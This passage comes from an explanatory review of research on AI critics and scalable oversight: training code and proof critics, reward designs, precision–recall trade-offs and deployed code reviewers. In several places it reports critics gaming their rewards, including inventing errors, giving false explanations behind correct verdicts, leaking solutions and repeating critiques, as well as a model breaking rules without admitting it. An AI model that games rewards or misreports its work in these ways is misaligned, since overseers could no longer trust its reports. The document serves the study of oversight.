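Most experiments on scalable oversight cannot settle this question because they record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge may reject a bad solution without identifying the error, which gives less reason to trust the method on new problems. They published five datasets, on subjects from medicine to coding, in which experts had verified solutions or marked their errors.

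In the closest recent measurement, by Kong and colleagues, experts marked 888 model-written proofs and explained the errors. Other models then checked the same proofs and had to justify their verdicts. A separate model compared each justification with the experts' explanation and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for reasons that matched the experts' |
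|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave no matching explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Across all the models tested, requiring a matching explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.3 points on average. Part of that drop probably comes from lucky rejections. GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. The same strictness would lead it to reject some invalid proofs for the wrong reason. A small drop doesn't show that a model is a good critic, either. Claude Opus 4.8's rejection rate fell by only 2.9 points, but it had missed most of the invalid proofs even before an explanation was required.

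A model can only point out the errors it detects, and it does not detect all of them. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini, given eight attempts at each of 86 competition problems, produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct answer for only 41.9%.

Training can improve a model's explanations of the errors it reports. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a proof checker rewarded only for giving the right score could earn the full reward while inventing errors. They added a reward for the quality of the reported errors, as judged by a second model. The average quality of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Because the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, a mathematician might judge the gain to be smaller.

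The problem is smaller when the checker only has to compare an answer with a set of documents. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), when models flagged an error, they cited one of the passages the researchers had altered 94.0–98.5% of the time.

A model's explanation is sometimes better than its verdict. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models a machine-learning experiment from a published paper beside a copy with one planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Many models changed their choice when the order was reversed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. When models chose the flawed version, they often mentioned the flaw but dismissed it, for example as standard practice. A person reading those explanations could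 learn of a flaw that the verdict alone would not reveal.

Citing the right sentence is weaker evidence that a model has detected an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, models often flagged both notes as containing errors. In an average of 38% of those pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes, even though it was correct in one of them.

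Other researchers look for knowledge of errors in a model's internal activity. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and trained a simple classifier on the activations of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifier separated corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, while the models' stated confidence was uninformative. But it was close to chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, so the information it found may have had little influence on what the models did. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence rather than write critiques.

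In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, and the models sometimes still reached the correct answer without ever mentioning the mistake. In those cases, someone reading the reasoning would not learn that it contained an error or that the model had corrected for it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to train models to report their own misconduct in a second output, separate from the main answer and rewarded only for honesty. Admitting a violation there does not lower the reward for the main answer. The Decoder reports that in stress tests, the model broke a rule without admitting it 4.4% of the time. A confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, which is a narrower question than whether its proof or program is correct.

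## Training critics with inserted errors and reinforcement learning

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate contractors' comments, so it also learned to overlook the flaws that contractors had missed. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem, because the critic writes its own critiques and training favours those that earn the highest reward. But a contractor who hasn't noticed a bug has no reason to reward the critique that finds it. To train CriticGPT, a code critic based on GPT-4, McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert at least one bug themselves, so that they would know about it.

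### Inserting a bug and ranking the critiques

The Python example from earlier sections comes from the paper's illustration of this process. A contractor changes ChatGPT's correct answer, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, to `[[]] * n` and describes the bug, the shared list, as if they had found it in a code review.

The contractor then runs a current critic on the altered code. If the critic spots the bug, the contractor tries a trickier one. The critic had to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors first worked against ChatGPT and later against an early CriticGPT.

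Next, the same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. In the illustration, one critique identifies the shared references, while another criticizes the function name `n_lists` as not very descriptive. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed another serious problem, and whether it contains a nitpick or a made-up problem. The contractor then gives each critique an overall rating. The form did not show who had written each critique, but contractors typically rated their own higher than independent raters did.

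The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF, with critiques instead of answers and a reward model fitted to the overall rankings. CriticGPT also uses the reward model to search among sampled critiques before returning one.

McAleese and colleagues say that the large majority of the training data came from altered code. Their published token counts suggest a more even mix, with about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

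### Why ordinary answers were not enough

Contractors could have compared critiques of ChatGPT's answers as they stood. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against relying on this:

- Many answers contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them does little to improve a critic.
- When there is a serious bug, contractors may not notice that a critique has missed it.
- Critiques sometimes make obscure claims that contractors struggle to verify.
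- Style affects which critique people prefer, so preferences can overstate how good a critic is.

An inserted bug gives the contractor something definite to look for. They can judge a critique by whether it mentions the shared list, rather than by how polished it is. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which critique was better overall when they had a description of an inserted bug. But knowing about one bug does not help a contractor check a critique's claims about the rest of the program, so inserted bugs only partly solve the problem of obscure claims.

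To test whether the insertions mattered, the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among contractors produced a poorer reward model. GPT-4 scored this test using the same questions as the human evaluations, and the researchers did not confirm the result with people.

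Inserted bugs could also have been easy to detect from superficial cues, such as looking unlike the surrounding code. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, although larger ones did better, which suggests that there was no trivial cue.

McAleese and colleagues also used the classifiers to compare detecting a flaw with describing it. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments on summaries, models' yes-or-no judgments were more useful than their critiques. In the newer study, however, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time even in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to elicit all of a model's knowledge of a program.

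### How well the critic did on its own

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught, they preferred its critiques 62.8% of the time. The published interval for that figure, 60.5–65.1%, is a 69% confidence interval. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 58–67%, and would still exclude 50%.

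The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The reviewers came from the workforce OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and the researchers expected that some people could outperform the models.

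They also estimated how much the critique training helped. They trained smaller GPT-4-type models in the same way and compared how often each one missed inserted bugs. Extending the trend for ChatGPT, they estimated it would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT used without its search step. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

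On natural bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), attributes this partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. The production version of ChatGPT had received more training data and compute than CriticGPT, so the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on its ordinary data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search beat this version on natural bugs in both recall (the share of real flaws a critic points out) and precision (the share of its claims that are true and worth making).

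### Whether inserted bugs stand in for natural ones

A critic trained on bugs that people insert might learn to find only that kind of bug. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find. CriticGPT still outperformed both human reviewers and ChatGPT on natural bugs, which shows that much of what it learned also applied to them.

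But CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without search, its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attribute to its greater caution and smaller training budget. Adding the search step made its critiques more comprehensive again.

The test on natural bugs also has a selection problem, because it includes only bugs that a person had already caught. An assistant would be most valuable for the bugs people miss, and the closest evidence on those is the review of "flawless" answers described in the first section. OpenAI also notes that the research dealt with errors a critic can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes can spread across many parts of an answer.

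The programs were also short. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT "was designed for simpler tasks" and had not been suitable for practical deployment. Their newer code reviewer can read a whole repository and run code.

### Having models insert the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs, hoping the bugs would look more like models' natural mistakes. *SPC* (2025) describes a similar system for step-by-step reasoning. A "sneaky generator" rewrites one step of a correct solution, and a critic has to catch the change. To check that the new step is wrong, another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair goes into the training game only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step succeed and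 none of those from the altered step do. This test confirms that the altered step leads to failed solutions, but not that it resembles a mistake the model would make by itself.

That resemblance seems to matter. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model insert errors into correct solutions and then critique and correct them. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting critiques and measured how often its corrections of new solutions reached the right answer. The rate fell from 53.0% before this training to 49.0% with 170,000 training examples. The inserted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. Unlike CriticGPT's contractors, the model did not have to keep trying until a critic missed the error.

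### Rewarding a correct verdict

Several systems from 2025 reward the critic with an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of tests, instead of human rankings. This makes training much cheaper but restricts it to problems whose answers somebody can already check, whereas McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended tasks that have no answer key.

The simplest check is whether the critic reaches the right verdict. The critic in *DeepCritic* reads a mathematical solution step by step and names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. After fine-tuning on about 4,500 long critiques, it trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. The score averaged over six test sets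 was 34.1 for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 54.1 after fine-tuning and 67.1 after reinforcement learning on 40,700 examples with human labels.

With 14,200 automatically labelled examples instead, the score reached 63.5. To produce those labels, a model tried to finish each solution from successive steps. A step was labelled as the first wrong one if every attempt from it failed and most attempts from each earlier step succeeded.

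A critic can earn this reward with a false explanation, and this appears to happen in an example that *DeepCritic* presents as a success. The problem concerns four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution calls the first integer x and their sum y², so 4x + 12 = y², and then states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper marks this step as wrong, and the trained critic also rejects it, on the grounds that y only has to be even.

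But if y is 4, the four integers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are odd. For x to be even, y − 2 and y + 2 must indeed both be divisible by 4. For example, when y is 6, the integers are 6, 8, 10 and 12. The solution skipped part of the argument, so marking the step as wrong could be justified. The critic's stated reason is still mistaken, and a reward based on the verdict would give the critic full credit.

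*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that training can make a critic's verdicts much more accurate without making its critiques much more useful for revision. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques, after removing any with a wrong verdict. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8%. When the model that had written the solutions revised them using these critiques, its accuracy was 15.0%, compared with 14.5% using critiques from the critic before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and its advice was vague.

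One remedy is to reward the explanation as well. Shao and colleagues did this by having a second model check the errors their proof checker reported.

### Rewarding a better revision

Another approach rewards the critic when its critique leads to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a system that does this for programming. A model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises the program. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. Only the critic changes during training.

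The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the training algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one critique out of four leads to a passing program, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

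On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the programming model solved 7.88% of the problems unaided, 8.36% when it criticized its own work and 11.76% with the trained critic. Five rounds of criticism and revision raised this to 16.24%. Five rounds with the critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.61% to 25.45%. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, however, a single round with the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to only 33.39%, while a round with the same critic before training raised it to 35.36%.

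This reward encourages a critic to help the model that revises the answer, but not necessarily to help a person. A critic could solve the problem itself and put the solution in the critique. *DeepCritic* reports this behavior in a DeepSeek reasoning model used as a critic. Although told to stop at the first mistake, it often went on to the final answer. With its help, a small Qwen model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.2% with the paper's own critic. The paper reports the 80.0% separately because it partly reflects the DeepSeek model's ability to solve the problems.

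A critic can also earn the reward by advising the programming model to start again, without identifying a flaw. In the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues used hints to make the critic recommend this for programs that failed completely. That may be good advice for a programming model, but it gives an evaluator nothing to verify.

### Combining the two rewards

A revision reward can also leave a critic poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of this reward on school mathematics problems. One rewarded correct revisions, and another subtracted the correctness of the original answer from that reward. These two gave similar results, as one would expect, because a critique can't change the original answer, so the subtraction doesn't affect which critique scores best. Both made the critic too cautious,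 so it preserved correct answers but encouraged the model revising them to leave many wrong ones unchanged.

The remaining version of the reward gave the critic 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This led the critic to favor changing answers, which repaired more wrong answers but made correct ones more likely to be changed to wrong ones. With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers but worse at judging the other kind.

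Xi and colleagues responded by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The third row shows results for the CTRL method, which Xi and colleagues applied to mathematics.

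| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy of the critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Revision reward only (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict reward, then both (*Critique-RL*) | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The verdicts improved much more than the revised answers did. The better verdicts may be the larger benefit for someone who uses a critic to decide whether to accept an answer.

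*RefCritic* puts both rewards in one formula:

reward = V + λ × R

V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R is the share of revised solutions that are correct, and it counts only when the original solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. With λ at 1, a critic that rightly rejects a solution receives a reward of 1.375 if three of eight revisions are correct, while a critic that wrongly approves the same solution receives 0.

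Training began with λ at 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then continued with λ at 1. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model's accuracy after revision rose from 18.5% at the end of the first phase to 21.2% at the end of the second. The revision reward added little for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025 and fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024. Tang, Xiang and colleagues also screened their fine-tuning data for critiques that gave away the solution, but the reward formula does not penalize such critiques.

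### Filtering a model's own critiques

A model can also generate its own training critiques, as long as a filter removes the bad ones. SCRIT, a system built by Tang, Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on the critiques that pass its filter rather than using reinforcement learning. The filter works much like a reward of 1 or 0.

Their Qwen model tended to "rubber-stamp" wrong solutions when it criticized them unaided, so they first showed it a correct solution to the same problem. The model analysed this reference solution, commented on each step of the other solution up to the first error, and wrote a corrected version. The same model then judged the correction without seeing the reference, and the researchers kept the critique only if the model found no error in the correction. Of 665,000 critiques, 342,000 passed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a balanced set of 170,000, leaving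 out the reference solutions so that it would learn to work without them.

The share of corrections that reached the right answer rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately incorrect solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. The model also became better at locating errors, with its average score rising from 37.8 to 45.0 on a measure similar to *DeepCritic*'s.

A model given the reference solution can appear to find the error by approving every intermediate step and then marking the last one wrong because the answers differ. Tang, Li and colleagues found critiques like this and designed the filter to remove them. When they left the filter out of a smaller training run, the error-location score fell by 3.0 points.

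But the filter checks only the correction, so a critique with a false explanation could pass if its correction followed the reference solution. The same model also acts as the judge, without a reference, and under those conditions it had uncritically approved wrong solutions. The share of critiques that passed fell from 91.8% for simple school problems to 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the training data contained relatively few examples from the hardest problems.

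### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Comparing the critic's comments with human comments on the same answer would reward the content of a critique directly. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when the reward measured recall, or how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote too many critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

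The researchers then switched to a measure that also accounted for precision. Late in a long training run, the model began to repeat critiques, and its reward for matching the human critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgments fell. The researchers were using a language model to compare the critiques with the human ones, so they changed its instructions to have it check for repeated arguments first.

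## Missed flaws, invented flaws and the trade between them

A critic can miss a real flaw or object to something that isn't one, and a single critique often mixes good claims with bad ones. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which CriticGPT reviews a function meant to open only files inside the directory `/safedir`. The function checks whether a file's path begins with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly objects that files in a directory such as `/safedir2` would also pass. But it also objects that the function opens files only for reading, which it suggests could create vulnerabilities, although the task never called for writing to files.

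Two measures keep these failures apart:

recall = real flaws the critic points out / all real flaws in the output

precision = claims that are true and worth making / all claims the critic makes

Suppose a function has two real flaws and a critique makes three claims, only one of which is right. The critique's recall, the share of real flaws it finds, is 50%, and its precision, the share of its claims that are right, is 33%. Evaluating a critic requires both measures, because it can get high recall by flagging every line and high precision by flagging only the most obvious bug.

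### Counting flaws that nobody has listed

To calculate recall, researchers need to know every real flaw, including those that nobody has noticed. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that human reviews can miss most of them. Human reviewers had originally identified 391 confirmed problems in 200 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from popular open-source projects. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the comments. This added 1,114 problems. A critic that found exactly the original 391 would have a recall of 100% on the first list and 26% on the expanded one.

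The longer list is still incomplete, because it contains only what those people and models found. All five models the researchers later tested had helped produce it, which probably inflates their measured recall.

Gaps in the list also lower measured precision, because a true complaint about an unlisted flaw counts as false. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined an expert list of 136 problems in 50 pull requests and found 41 concerns missing from it that at least three independent review tools had raised. Many of those they inspected were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. At least three problems on the expert list were wrong or debatable.

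Inserting errors gives researchers a reliable but incomplete list of flaws. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 150 errors planted in 30 test items and counts a correct report of any other defect as a false alarm. For a similar reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) replaces written comments with program tests, which are less ambiguous. But the tests come from human reviews, so they don't cover flaws the reviewers missed.

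Even deciding whether one claim is true can be hard. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that very experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had also dismissed comments on their own code, then found after investigating for an hour that the comments were correct.

### Why longer critiques find more and invent more

Suppose a critic has four complaints about a program, with a 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right. If it makes only the first, it will report 0.9 real flaws and 0.1 false ones on average. If it makes all four, it will report 1.9 real flaws and 2.1 false ones. Recall more than doubles, while precision falls from 90% to 47.5%. Recall rises and precision falls whenever a critic starts with the complaints most likely to be right and adds less likely ones.

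Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw. Models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones.

A reviewer that finds more real flaws can also report many more false ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet first as an agent that could explore the code. It wrote few comments, with a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1%. When it was given only the changed code and a description, it wrote about 19 times as many comments. Precision fell to 8.7% and recall rose to 42.9%. That works out to roughly 7,000 extra comments to cover about 490 more of the listed problems, or around 13 unmatched comments for each additional problem found. Some of the unmatched comments may have been true.

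However, writing less makes a critic more precise only if it can pick out its good complaints. GPT-5.2 also wrote few comments as an agent, but its precision was only 9.9% and its recall 3.0%.

### The same critic with fewer flaws to find

Precision also depends on how many outputs are flawed. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, 200 of them flawed, and flags 80% of the flawed answers and 15% of the sound ones. For simplicity, each flag counts as one claim.

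| | 200 flawed answers in 1,000 | 50 flawed answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Sound answers flagged (15%) | 120 | 142.5 |
| Precision | 57% | 22% |
| Flags to check per flaw found | 1.75 | 4.6 |

The general formula is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of answers that are flawed, r is the share of flawed answers the critic flags, and f is the share of sound answers it flags. In the second column the critic is exactly as good as before, but there are fewer flaws to find and more sound answers to flag by mistake. If an evaluator needs ten minutes to check a flag, each flaw found costs about 18 minutes in the first case and 46 in the second.

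As policies improve, therefore, the same critic wastes more of the evaluator's time. To get back to a precision of 57% without missing more flaws, it would have to cut its false alarm rate on sound answers from 15% to about 3%. However, unflagged answers become safer to accept, since 5.6% of them are flawed in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

The rates at which real critics miss and invent flaws will change as policies change. Critics built on better models should improve, but better policies may also leave flaws that are harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on known issues in the company's own code. It consistently caught a smaller share of the issues in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, than in code written by people.

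Evaluators can recover some of the lost time by checking the most promising critiques first. When McAleese and colleagues looked for problems in "flawless" ChatGPT answers, they tried ranking the answers by the reward model's score for each critique. Starting with the highest scores raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the rate of hallucinated ones.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

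McAleese and colleagues also used the reward model to control how much CriticGPT wrote. Its critiques consist of highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the model keep adding highlights and then chooses among the results:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a highlight, so the model has to quote a passage and criticize it. It samples four versions.
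2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program inserts the marker again at the end of each of these and samples four continuations of each, making eight longer critiques.
4. It repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 28. From all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

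reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.5, while another has four highlights and a score of 1.1. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the program picks the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so it picks the longer one. A critique padded with poor complaints will still lose more on its reward score than it gains from its length.

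The researchers tried four settings of the modifier, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. On natural bugs, each step towards longer critiques made them more comprehensive but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting that averages four highlights. Anyone who wants a different balance can change the modifier without retraining the model. The same search and reward model also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's, so the search was not a substitute for training the critic.

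McAleese and colleagues do not know which point on the curve is best for RLHF. A missed flaw can lead to a reward for a bad answer. A hallucinated flaw wastes the evaluator's time and, if the evaluator believes it, can lower the rating of a good answer. To compare these harms, the researchers would have had to collect data and train a policy separately for each setting, which was too expensive. They also acknowledge that the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs remained quite high even after their improvements.

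### Code reviewers in daily use

For the code reviewer that OpenAI released with Codex in 2025, Trębacz and colleagues chose precision over recall, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug now saves an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 15 minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If fixing the bug now would save ten hours, a chance of just over 4% is enough. The best trade-off therefore differs between a personal notebook and a critical system, and OpenAI lets developers adjust it through written instructions. For automated checks during training, where no person has to read every comment, Trębacz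 and colleagues prefer to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. The lower figure could mean that the reviewer's comments on Codex's work were less precise, though the people responsible for that code may also have been less inclined to act on them.

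Outside researchers have since measured deployed tools on a large scale. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues followed 15 tools on public projects between February and April 2026. They counted a comment as useful if the developer then fixed the problem, and calculated recall from the problems that developers fixed after the review. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 defects that developers later repaired to the pull requests that introduced them, and had AI reviewers examine those changes. Earlier reviewers had presumably missed the defects, since the projects had accepted the changes. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on how many of the human reviewers' points they could find from the changed code alone.

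| Study | Reviewers | Flaws counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues | 15 deployed tools (median) | Problems developers fixed | 63.4% | 35.5% |
| Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues | Commercial tools (median) | Expert list of 136 problems | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Best two systems, using OpenAI models from 2025 | One known defect per change | – | About 33% |
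| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | One known defect per change | 78.0% of comments useful | 8.1% |
| Kumar | Eight models | Problems human reviewers raised | – | 15–31% |

The first two rows show how much the scores depend on the standard used. Developers fix only the problems they care about, and a problem that both the tool and the developer missed is never counted, so the true recall is probably below 35.5%. Developers also ignore some valid comments, which lowers the measured precision. As a check, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues asked experts to assess 150 comments, and the experts judged that 60.7% identified a real problem. Some members of the team work for companies that sell tools in the comparison.

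The tools balance precision and recall differently. In one month of the data, Codex had a precision of 67% and a recall of 34%, while CodeRabbit, which comments more freely, had 55% and 50%. Recall fell sharply with the size of the change, from 59.9% for changes of up to 50 lines to 26.0% for those of 1,000 lines or more, while precision fell only from 66.9% to 56.7%. A developer reading the comments on a large change would therefore see little sign that the tool was missing a much larger share of the flaws.

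Gemini Code Assist is the clearest case of this problem. Language models acting as judges rated most of its comments useful, yet it found fewer than one in twelve of the known defects. Pereira and colleagues conclude that teams should test a reviewer on known defects before deploying it. The study's labels are also uncertain, because when three experts classified 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

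Noise remains a complaint about these tools. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 98 abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the comments dealt with important matters such as crashes, security or design. The researchers identified these comments mainly by keywords. They did not measure successful pull requests the same way, so the result doesn't show that noisy reviews caused the others to be abandoned.

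Some changes improve both precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. But all eight models Kumar tested did worse when the prompt included more of the surrounding code. The results may differ because Kumar's models received a fixed selection of text, while GPT-5 could search for relevant context.

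Another approach is to filter comments after the critic has written them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a system that removes a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it. Measured against a list of 1,505 problems, the system had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. Two versions of the coding agent Claude Code had higher recall on the same list, at 23–29%, but their precision was only 7–8%.

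### Error reports on the work of agents

Critics now also review trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three experienced data scientists judge 1,131 error reports that language models had written about agents handling customer-service requests or analysing data. A model examined each step using only what had happened up to that point, and reported whether the step contained an error and why. The data scientists could see the whole trajectory when they judged the reports.

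| Model writing the reports | Reports | Correct place and explanation | Correct place, poor explanation | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

About three-quarters of the reports pointed to a real error, but only half also explained it correctly. A report with a poor explanation may still lead an evaluator to the right step, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real error after finding that the stated reason is wrong. The instructions probably added to the false alarms because they told the models to report any error, including unnecessary or inefficient steps.

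With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B produced more fully correct reports (250, up from 157) and fewer false alarms (68, down from 187). Qwen3-235B was about as precise as GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, but it produced only 148 fully correct reports on the same trajectories, so it must have missed or misexplained many errors that GPT-OSS-120B described correctly.

We don't know how many errors every model missed, because Pisupati and colleagues asked people to check only the steps that a model had flagged. Searching the remaining steps would have meant doing the original evaluation by hand. Even the limited check took about 20 minutes per customer service trajectory and 30 minutes per data analysis trajectory.

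## Models that critique and correct their own answers

Checking a critic's reports by hand is slow, so it would help if models fixed their own mistakes before a person judged the answer. Researchers use "self-correction" for several procedures. The faulty Python function from earlier sections uses `[[]] * n`, which repeats one list instead of making n separate ones. The model that wrote it could write a critique and leave a programmer to decide whether the critique is right. It could run a test that adds an item to one list, find that the item appears in all of them, and revise the code. Or it could reread the code and revise it without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this last procedure intrinsic self-correction.

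A programmer who receives a false critique loses time checking it, but a test may refute it. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no outside feedback, so nothing prevents a false critique from turning a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Why checking could be easier than answering

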